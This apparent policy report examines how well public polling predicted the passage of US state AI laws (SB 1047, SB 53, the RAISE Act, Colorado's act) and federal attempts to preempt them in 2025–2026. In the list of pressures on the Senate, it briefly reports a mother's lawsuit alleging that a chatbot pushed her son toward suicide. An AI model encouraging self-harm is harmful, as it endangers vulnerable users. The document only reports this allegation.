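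Pass rates for AI bills vary much more between states than public opinion probably does. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) found that, in the five most common topic areas of 2025, New York legislators considered 76 AI bills and passed relatively few, while Texas legislators considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. The two legislatures' habits probably explain this gap better than differences in opinion do, since members in some states introduce many bills that nobody expects to pass.

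### California's veto and the law that followed

SB 1047, the California safety bill that was the subject of at least seven polls in 2024, had about 60% support in the polls that gave both sides' arguments. Support was initially higher in the state Senate, which passed an early version 32–1, according to The American Prospect. In August, after months of lobbying and several rounds of amendments, the Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the Senate approved the final text 29–9, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments made the bill milder.

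Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with personal ties to Governor Gavin Newsom, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist, the first time it had formally lobbied in California. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and Anthropic wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The sponsors also had polls to cite, including one in which 75% of the state's Latino voters supported the bill. Economic Security Project Action included that result in its press release.

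Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto letter that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also warned about holding back useful innovation. No pollster had asked whether Californians wanted smaller models covered too, so the polls offered no evidence on his first objection. Newsom could agree with the majority that AI needed safety rules and still reject this bill.

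Astral Codex Ten considers the stated reason insincere, because opponents had complained that the bill might cover small developers and hardly anyone had complained that it exempted them. It suggests that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him defeat the 2021 recall attempt. That account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side, and nobody outside the governor's office can confirm the motive. Newsom also signed a related bill a year later, which the account would need to explain.

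The legislature did not try to override the veto. An override needs 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The Senate had passed the bill with two more votes than an override needs, but the Assembly's 49 votes were five short. Several members had not voted, which let them avoid taking a side on a bill with both popular support and rich opponents.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework for their most advanced models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. It also protects whistleblowers. It dropped SB 1047's yearly outside audits, the requirement that a company be able to shut its model down, and the general duty of reasonable care that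 the attorney general could have enforced in court. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

Popularity poorly explains which parts of the bill survived. In July 2024, most Californians were unsure about CalCompute, its public computing platform for AI research. The bill included CalCompute because Economic Security Project Action wanted it and had combined its wish list with that of the AI safety groups. SB 53 kept a version of CalCompute but dropped the shutdown requirement, although a guaranteed off switch later proved one of the most popular ideas in AI polling.

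California has since moved part of the way back towards SB 1047. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed legislation on independent audits that month (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Respondents who supported audits in 2024 may eventually get some of them, though through a process that pollsters did not describe.

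### The RAISE Act and its successor in Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. That version would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model, one of the most powerful then available, if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December after negotiating changes with its sponsors. The agreed version dropped this ban and cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. According to the law firm Orrick's monthly update, *AI Law Center* (2026), the act still required developers to adopt a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 limited the main duties to developers with more than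 $500 million in revenue.

Both chambers had passed the original bill almost unanimously, with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but they still accepted a weaker law. New York governors commonly agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session, and the sponsors evidently preferred a guaranteed law to a fight. The votes were therefore as poor a guide to the final text as the polls were.

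The closest poll questions are from Verasight, which found 89% support for publishing safety-test results and 89% for independent review. New Yorkers who wanted more openness got much of what they asked for, while those who wanted dangerous models kept off the market got less.

Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in Illinois on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It added a yearly outside audit, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act required. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois bill, according to Engine. The bill's main duties resembled those OpenAI already faced in two other states, so complying added little cost.

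AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. AEI is a free-market think tank, so its approval is a good sign of how far the idea had moved from the SB 1047 fight. However, Babwah Brennen found only a handful of states with similar bills in 2026, and only Illinois was close to enacting one. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. The proposal had become law in three states, although support for it was near 90% in a national poll.

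### One poll result and three outcomes

Colorado, Virginia and Texas all considered broad bills on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. In the best poll on the subject, by the Program for Public Consultation, 79% favoured making such systems pass tests before use. The poll question matches the bills only roughly, because they relied more on companies' own precautions than on government tests. But it matches all three about equally well, and the bills had very different outcomes.

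Colorado passed its law first. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 despite his public reservations. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and was originally due to take effect in February 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In 2025 the bill's sponsor proposed to cut it back, the parties failed to agree, and the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many technology companies warned that they would avoid doing business in the state. The California Chamber of Commerce had included the same argument in its SB 1047 poll.

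On 14 May 2026, a few weeks before Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to start, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law's duties on transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights, which apply when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. People can ask for human review in some cases. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

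The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but that is uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state had suspended enforcement after Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April, while the attorney general went ahead with a hearing on detailed rules. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad bipartisan support for the rewrite, and one of its sponsors was Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original. A poll could probably have found majority support for either version.

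Virginia legislators narrowly passed HB 2094, a bill similar to Colorado's, in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, arguing that it would burden businesses and that existing laws already protected consumers. MultiState counted about a dozen bills that year placing broad duties on companies that use AI. None of the bills on discrimination became law, though Virginia's came closest.

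**Texas** started with an ambitious bill by Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione and ended with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. MultiState notes that the final version dropped many of the duties for private companies and kept them only for public agencies. The law forbids using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results for different groups are not enough to show that a company intended to discriminate, so the ban is much harder to enforce than the rules Colorado originally planned.

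One state enacted such a law and then abandoned it, the governor of another vetoed one, and a third state passed one without most of its private-sector duties. Nobody could have predicted these outcomes in 2024 from the 79% alone. Babwah Brennen writes that the broad approach had collapsed almost completely by 2026. States still passed narrower consumer laws, including at least six limiting how health insurers use AI, in places as different as Iowa and Washington.

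### Children and chatbots

Bills on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation or emotional support, have done better. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators to tell children that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. On the same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children off companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He thought the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

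These two decisions are a useful test because the governor, the electorate, the day and the subject were the same. A poll showing that Californians worried about children and chatbots would have counted as support for both bills. The bills differed in how much they would have restricted companies, which a general poll question does not measure.

Some of the stricter ideas soon returned in SB 1119, which passed the Senate in May 2026 (Steptoe, 2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September. According to Tobey and colleagues, it adds age verification, a documented risk assessment for child users, independent child-safety audits and default limits on how long a child can chat. The audits and the risk assessment go beyond what any other state requires.

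Elsewhere, legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14, eight of them in states run by Republicans and six in states run by Democrats. Chatbots were the most active subject of the year, but their pass rate of at most 14% was hardly better than the average for all AI bills. Republican bills were more likely than Democratic ones to contain strong age checks and parental controls.

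### Two statewide freezes on data centers

In June 2026 New York became the second state whose legislature voted to halt large data centers. *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban 2026) describes a 12-month freeze on permits. Maine's governor had vetoed a moratorium that spring. Annenberg's surveys show national opinion was moving toward the legislators' position at the time.

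Hochul imposed a one-year pause on large data centers by executive order on 14 July, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). The governor neither signed nor vetoed the New York bill that summer. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes the governor's concerns about utility bills, water and noise. The legislature's curbs on data centers were still awaiting a decision in early September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

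Public opposition may well have made Hochul, who faced voters that November, act sooner. But she issued an order, which she or a successor can withdraw, whereas the legislature had voted for a statute. If a feasible policy must also remain law, this was a smaller success than the headlines suggested. Maine's bill had similar national support, and voters in several Maine towns chose local moratoriums that autumn, but the veto of the state bill stood.

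### Scoring the polls

The table compares each of ten bills with the closest available poll question. The SB 1047 figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's joint poll with Dean Ball. The others are national results from Verasight (89%), the Program for Public Consultation (79%) and Annenberg (68% and 61%). In the last column, a year counts as partly foreseeable if, before it began, the legislative calendar, an official's public commitment or laws in other states pointed to it.

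| Bill | Closest poll question | Did it become law? | Did the polled content survive? | Was the year foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | The bill itself, 62% | No, veto in 2024 | Partly, in later laws | – |
| California SB 53 | Publishing safety tests, 89% | Yes, 2025 | Mostly | Partly |
| New York RAISE Act | Publishing safety tests, 89% | Yes, 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Illinois frontier law | Independent review, 89% | Yes, 2026 | Yes | Partly |
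| Colorado SB 24-205 | Testing decision systems, 79% | Yes, 2024, but repealed before it started | No | No |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Testing decision systems, 79% | No, veto in 2025 | No | – |
| Texas HB 149 | Testing decision systems, 79% | Yes, 2025 | Little | Partly |
| California SB 243 | Government has done too little on AI, 68% | Yes, 2025 | The question named no rule | No |
| New York data center freeze | Opposing a data center nearby, 61% | Not by September 2026 | Yes, but by executive order | – |
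| Maine data center freeze | Opposing a data center nearby, 61% | No, veto in 2026 | No | – |

A forecaster who expected every proposal with more than 60% support to become law would have predicted ten laws. Six bills became law, and five of those were still on the books in December 2026. Only three of the six kept most of what the matching poll question described. When the year of passage could be predicted, the evidence came from sources other than polls. Texas, for example, holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a bill that failed in 2025 would normally have had to wait until 2027.

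Most of the gap in average support between the successful bills (82%) and the other four (66%) comes from differences in the polling questions. The 89% results come from a list of proposals without opposing arguments, while the 62% for SB 1047 comes from a two-sided question. Using the sponsor's own figure of 77% for SB 1047, and excluding people with no preference from the data center figure (which makes it 81%), raises the unsuccessful bills' average to about 80%, almost the same as that of the successful ones.

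### Why a high topline cannot pick the winners

A signal helps a forecaster only if it appears more often before success than before failure. The likelihood ratio measures this, by dividing how often the signal appears when an event is going to happen by how often it appears when it is not. Suppose that 95% of the AI bills that pass would poll above 60%, but so would 90% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Forecasters multiply it by the odds they started with:

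new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

MultiState's 12% pass rate gives starting odds of 12 to 88, or 0.136. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.06 gives 0.144, so learning that a bill polls above 60% raises its chance of passing from 12% to only 12.6%. For the bill to reach even odds, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 7, for example if 70% of the bills that passed had polled above 60% but only 10% of those that failed had.

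The 95% and 90% are assumptions, since nobody has polled all 1,208 bills. They are realistic, though, because nearly every proposal wins a majority when pollsters test many at once. If all the 2025 bills had polled above 60%, a forecaster who predicted that every bill above that threshold would become law would have been wrong about 1,064 of them by the end of the year.

This is compatible with Lax and Phillips's finding that states are more likely to adopt popular policies. Their 39 policies ranged from very unpopular to very popular, so popularity could help explain which ones states adopted. Popularity may still matter for AI proposals, but it is a poor way to tell which will become law, because nearly all of them are popular.

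Low support is more informative than high support because it is rarer. The few unpopular proposals include slowing the overall pace of AI development, and banning more powerful systems when mandatory standards are the alternative. None of the laws that MultiState or Babwah Brennen describes does either. Polls can therefore show advocates that a proposal is in trouble, but once support is comfortably above half, they add little information about its chances of becoming law.

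A bill's cost to organised opponents is a better guide to its fate. Deepfake restrictions accounted for 67 of the 144 laws in 2025, and few companies want to defend sexual deepfakes. SB 1047, the Colorado act and the original Texas bill all placed expensive duties on firms that could afford lobbyists, and all three lost those duties or failed. The frontier-model bills that succeeded mainly required companies to publish and report, which several of the largest already did voluntarily. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), from a trade association of technology firms, objects to broad definitions, complicated compliance rules and wide liability, and calls for "targeted, practical safeguards". Resistance is likely to continue on those points.

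### How far ten bills can settle the question

Ten bills are too few for a statistical test. All of them reached a governor, which most bills never do, so their success rate can't be used to estimate an ordinary bill's chances. Some bills share a poll question, so the table has only six different poll results.

Groups usually commission a poll on a particular bill when they expect a fight, which could hide a real link between popularity and success. If popular bills without opponents pass without being polled, as the deepfake laws probably did, then the polled bills are the ones that met strong resistance, and popularity will seem to matter less than it does across all bills. But advocates cite polls on contested bills, so the weaker link among those bills is the relevant one for judging such a citation.

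National polls are also an imperfect measure of opinion in a single state. The error is probably small for general questions, because the AI Policy Institute found the same support for guardrails in a group of eight states as in ten competitive House districts. It is probably larger for data centers, where opinion depends on how far people live from them. Several of the polls came after the events. Verasight interviewed people after California and New York had acted, and the Program for Public Consultation after Virginia's veto. The table uses the polls as evidence of how popular the ideas were, not as forecasts.

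Nobody appears to have published a study comparing public opinion on AI across the fifty states with their AI laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, comes close in its subtitle, which claims that state AI policies reveal what Americans want. But inferring public opinion from the laws cannot also show that public opinion produced them. A proper study would estimate each state's support for the same specific rule, as Lax and Phillips did for other policies, and then check which states adopted it. It would also include states that considered a bill and rejected it, and account for party control and lobbying.

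Party control may explain less than expected about which states pass AI laws. By July 2026, 61% of states under full Republican control (the governorship and both legislative chambers) had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 69% of states under full Democratic control. But those figures cover all kinds of AI laws, and all three frontier laws came from Democratic states. Polls on transparency would not have shown that difference, because Republican voters support transparency too.

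### Whether SB 1047's popularity helped SB 53

The best case for the polls is that they were right about SB 1047 but a year early. On the day he vetoed it, Newsom named a group of expert advisers on AI, having already signed several narrower AI bills. Astral Codex Ten read this as an attempt to look strong on AI after rejecting the main bill. These steps suggest that he expected the veto to cause him trouble. The advisers' report in June 2025 recommended transparency rules, and SB 53 followed in September.

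California has repeated the pattern. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, then signed SB 1119, which covers some of the same ground, in 2026. He also vetoed a 2025 bill on employers' use of automated decisions, then signed a different version, SB 947, in September 2026. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes SB 947 as a ban on relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers. In all three cases, a veto delayed the policy by about a year, and a later bill on the same popular subject became law. If popularity works this slowly, checking whether one bill passed in one session underestimates its effect.

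Popularity was probably not the main cause. Opinion was about as favourable in 2024, when Newsom vetoed the first bill, as in 2025, when he signed the second, so a change in opinion cannot explain his change of decision. The second bill dropped the first one's audits, shutdown requirement and most of its legal liability. Similarly, 79% of respondents supported testing decision systems, but Virginia's broad anti-discrimination bill did not become law and Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one.

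The subjects that returned in California had determined organisations behind them. Wiener and the AI safety groups wrote another frontier bill, and unions campaigned for SB 947. The president of the California Federation of Labor Unions spoke in the governor's announcement of the signing. A poll can help such groups tell a governor that signing is safe, but they would probably have come back without one.

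Popularity therefore probably made some frontier AI law more likely within a couple of years, but it had little influence on which law passed. Without the 2024 polls, Newsom might have found it easier to drop the subject after the veto, though this can't be tested. As a rough judgement, wide support removed one reason for a governor to refuse, while the cost to industry determined what the governor would accept.

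Ball, the sceptic who had helped write the fairest SB 1047 poll, was a better guide to the outcome than any poll's headline result. After the veto, Ball urged the bill's supporters to break it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and predicted that a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible. California enacted transparency and whistleblower rules in 2025. Connecticut adopted whistleblower rules in 2026, and Illinois added audits. Some of SB 1047's supporters had warned the industry that the next bill would be harsher, but the next one Newsom signed was considerably milder.

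## Polls and the federal attempts to override state AI laws

In the states, popular AI policies needed legislators to act, and often they did not. When Congress considered AI policy in 2025 and 2026, the majority in polls mostly wanted to stop preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Republican leaders, the White House and much of the technology industry tried several times to pass it. The status quo favored their opponents, because state AI laws stay in force until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

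### The ten-year ban

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed President Trump's budget bill, which would bar state and local governments from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* quotes the clause, which covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause put no federal rules in their place. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was holding American companies back in their competition with China.

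Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters from Echelon Insights, a firm with Republican founders. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that 59% opposed using the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Mahoning Matters, 25% supported it. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

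That question named the ban's length and the bill containing it, and gave no arguments. Other questions in the poll were slanted. In one, 81% agreed that AI brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That is 22 points more than the share who sided with the states on the plain question, and the press release lists the 81% first.

The conservative Institute for Family Studies used plainer wording in a YouGov poll, which asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation that "would block states from regulating AI for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports 55% opposed, 18% in favour and 27% unsure. Net support was −37, close to Echelon's −34. The institute notes that Americans were unaware of the clause when the House passed it, so both polls measured reactions to a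 description, and few of those opinions can have been firm.

### A poll with the opposite result

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 2,065 registered voters in early June. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) reports that 71% preferred a single national policy on AI development, while 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own". This question had no "don't know" option, which 14% to 23% of respondents chose on the survey's other questions about state and national rules.

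The bigger problem was that the poll asked respondents to choose between a single national policy and state rules, when the budget bill would have removed state rules without creating a national policy. Respondents also could not choose to have both national and state rules. The pollster then asked nine more questions, mostly about Chinese competition and burdens on startups, and repeated the choice. Support for a single policy rose to 76%, which TechNet put in its key findings. The nine questions added only about five points, so the wording of the original choice affected the result more than they did.

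The trade association repeated the survey in November. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) summarises one result as showing that 68% of voters believe state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The actual statement was about "national security standards", which few people would want local government to set.

*National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters in the same week. The poll offered the option that TechNet had left out, a minimum federal standard that states could add to. That option was chosen by 53%, against 34% for a single national standard that states could not add to.

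| Poll | Dates | What respondents judged | For an override or national lead | For state laws or state lead | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 20–22 May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state regulation, in the budget bill | 25% | 59% | – |
| TechNet | 3–4 June 2025 | One national policy or fifty state ones | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies | 18 June 2025 | Ten-year block on state regulation | 18% | 55% | 27% |
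| TechNet | 22–24 November 2025 | One national policy or fifty state ones | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress | 24–25 November 2025 | One national standard, or a federal minimum that states can add to | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | Whether Washington or the states should take the lead | 52% | 15% | 33% |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the most neutral of these questions, and its panel is a random sample. People can want Washington to lead on AI without wanting it to block state laws, so the Annenberg result supports TechNet less than it seems to. In the Echelon poll, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. The TechNet and Common Sense polls therefore hardly conflict. Voters like the general idea of a national policy, but they opposed the provision that was before Congress by more than two to one.

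### How the Senate came to vote 99–1

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd Rule requires each provision of such a bill to be about the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal money. States regulating AI would lose subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

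Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the manoeuvre backfired. Cruz's plan included $500 million for AI, but advocacy groups warned that states could lose access to the whole $42 billion broadband programme. This gave Republican-run rural states a financial reason to object to an idea their party's leaders supported.

The accounts of what happened next name four sources of pressure:

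- **Governors.** Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary.
- **State attorneys general and legislators.** Forty attorneys general opposed it, along with legislators from all fifty states.
- **Child-safety groups and parents.** Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to senators that the ban would give companies a licence to market dangerous products.
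- **The country music industry.** Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect it.

Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version that exempted some laws on children and artists. Advocacy groups told Blackburn that Tennessee's protections would still be at risk, because the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 on 1 July, with Cruz voting for it. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against it.

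The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the ban greatly overstates how safe the state laws had been. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz's view that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. The head of Common Sense Media, which opposed the ban, thought only hours before the vote that it might survive. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) also reports momentum behind the compromise. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to remove the clause. One senator's change of mind may have decided the matter. Once the clause was certain to fail, other Republicans had little reason to go on record for it.

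Public opinion probably played a supporting part in the ban's defeat in the Senate. Common Sense Media cited its poll when it delivered the petition described in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, and Republican senators could take some comfort from their own voters' opposition to the ban. But neither Axios nor Brown and O'Brien mention polls as a reason for the defeat, and nor does Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Governors and attorneys general had their own powers and budgets to defend and would have objected whatever the polls found. The House had passed the ban in the same week that 59% of voters in an Echelon poll opposed it. Opinion did not change between the House and Senate votes, but organised opposition grew quickly.

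### The defence bill

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, showed interest in adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military bill that Congress almost always passes. YouGov polled voters on this plan for the Institute for Family Studies and found 57% opposed and 19% in favour, almost the same result as in June. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%.

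Demand Progress found that Republican opposition to preemption was weak. Asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, Republicans said yes by 47% to 41%. When the poll then described the preemption plan as a fight between the parties and gave each side's argument, Republicans sided with their own party by 44% to 32%. If the fight delayed the military bill, 64% of Republicans would blame the Democrats and 16% their own party. Republican leaders could therefore expect most of their voters to forgive them for preemption, even though more of those voters opposed it than supported it.

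Opponents of preemption also used polls that did not address it. That autumn, Public Citizen cited Gallup's finding that 97% of Americans agree AI safety and security should be subject to rules. TechNet could have cited the same figure, because it does not show which government Americans want to write the rules.

The defence bill went ahead without preemption. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Trump responded to the two failures in Congress with an executive order telling White House officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of the House, had warned that a draft of the order would create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and would withhold broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump still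 needed Congress or the courts for a full override.

### The drafts of 2026

Supporters of preemption then narrowed their request, and in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition asked Congress in January for temporary preemption while lawmakers developed a lasting framework. The White House repeated its own request for preemption in March. In its *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), Common Sense Media repeated the objection that federal law should set a floor that states can build on.

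Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on 4 June with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

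Its opponents had polled both sponsors' districts in May. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reports in *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) that 56% of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening them. It also surveyed 637 likely voters in Trahan's district.

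These polls gave members figures for their own voters shortly before a decision, much as the New Mexico experiment did, but they were much weaker evidence. "Weaken" is a loaded word, and the group's announcement gives no figure for support. The voters polled also answered three weeks before the draft was public, so they could not weigh the federal duties it offered in exchange. Both members published the override anyway. Opponents also ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, and one safety group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but rejected the preemption.

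Obernolte and Trahan released their text for comment before introducing a bill. In September, Senate negotiators, including Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were working on a different plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan with a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, a government power to block a model's release, and an override of state laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI before the summer recess.

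Pressure to act was high that month. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found legislators more willing to regulate but no quick path to regulation. By the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

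Anthropic was also circulating a bill in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass by the start of January lapses and must be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that Democrats will then control both chambers, and thinks a federal standard is possible, although the election did not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto bills. A Democratic Congress might prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed, the option 53% chose in the Demand Progress poll, but companies that want preemption would have much less reason to support it.

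### Federal policy without a vote in Congress

While Congress negotiated, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced AI models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order requested access up to 30 days before release and stated that it did not require a license. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

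Polls had predicted the general direction. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20-to-1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* found that 88% wanted the government to evaluate AI systems for national security. In a Fox News (2026) poll completed two weeks before the order, most voters called federal action on AI urgent. But large majorities had wanted rules for years, including while the administration opposed testing models before release. The Institute for Family Studies dates the administration's change of position to the spring of 2026, and steady public support cannot explain that timing.

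Polls were a worse guide to the method the government chose. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory to voluntary review by about three to one, but the order made review voluntary. None of the polls described here included a question on whether the government should use export controls to take an American company's product off the market. TechNet had asked in November who should decide on AI laws, and 49% chose Congress, 17% the president and 14% someone else.

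Presidents can issue orders that go against public opinion as easily as orders that follow it. Trump's order against state AI laws came weeks after a poll found three-to-one opposition to Congress blocking them, while the order of June 2026 moved towards something most voters wanted. Neither order needed a majority in Congress, but both are easier to undo than a statute, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. The June measures were therefore not a success for AI safety legislation, even though they affected companies more than most of the state laws had.

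### Blocking and enacting

Polls seem to be more useful for predicting that a proposal will meet resistance than that it will pass. The override had the support of the president, the chair of the relevant Senate committee, some of the world's richest companies and the leaders of the party that controlled both chambers. They tried twice in 2025 to attach it to bills that Congress was almost certain to pass, and failed both times. Polls showed larger majorities for federal safety rules, but those did not pass either. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported strong support in political battlegrounds for a new AI agency and government-designed safety tests, and suggested that pressure on lawmakers would grow. Congress had created neither by December.

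This is partly because a bill can fail at so many stages, and partly because majority opposition is rare and therefore informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that most people oppose 5% of the proposals that eventually pass and 15% of those that fail. Majority opposition then has a likelihood ratio of one-third, which would lower a proposal's chance of passing from 50% to 25%, or from 10% to under 4%. Majority opposition is most useful as a warning about proposals with powerful backers, since others were unlikely to pass anyway.

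The evidence for this asymmetry is suggestive at best. Most federal proposals fail, so a forecaster could have ignored polls, predicted that every AI bill in Congress would fail, and been right nearly every time. The two defeats of 2025 involved the same idea, many of the same people and the same opposing coalition, so they are closer to one case than two. Voters and governors both opposed the proposals, and the governors' influence was easier to see. A senator who wanted to ignore the Echelon poll could have cited TechNet's 71%, so a poll is a useful warning of resistance only if its question describes what the bill would do.

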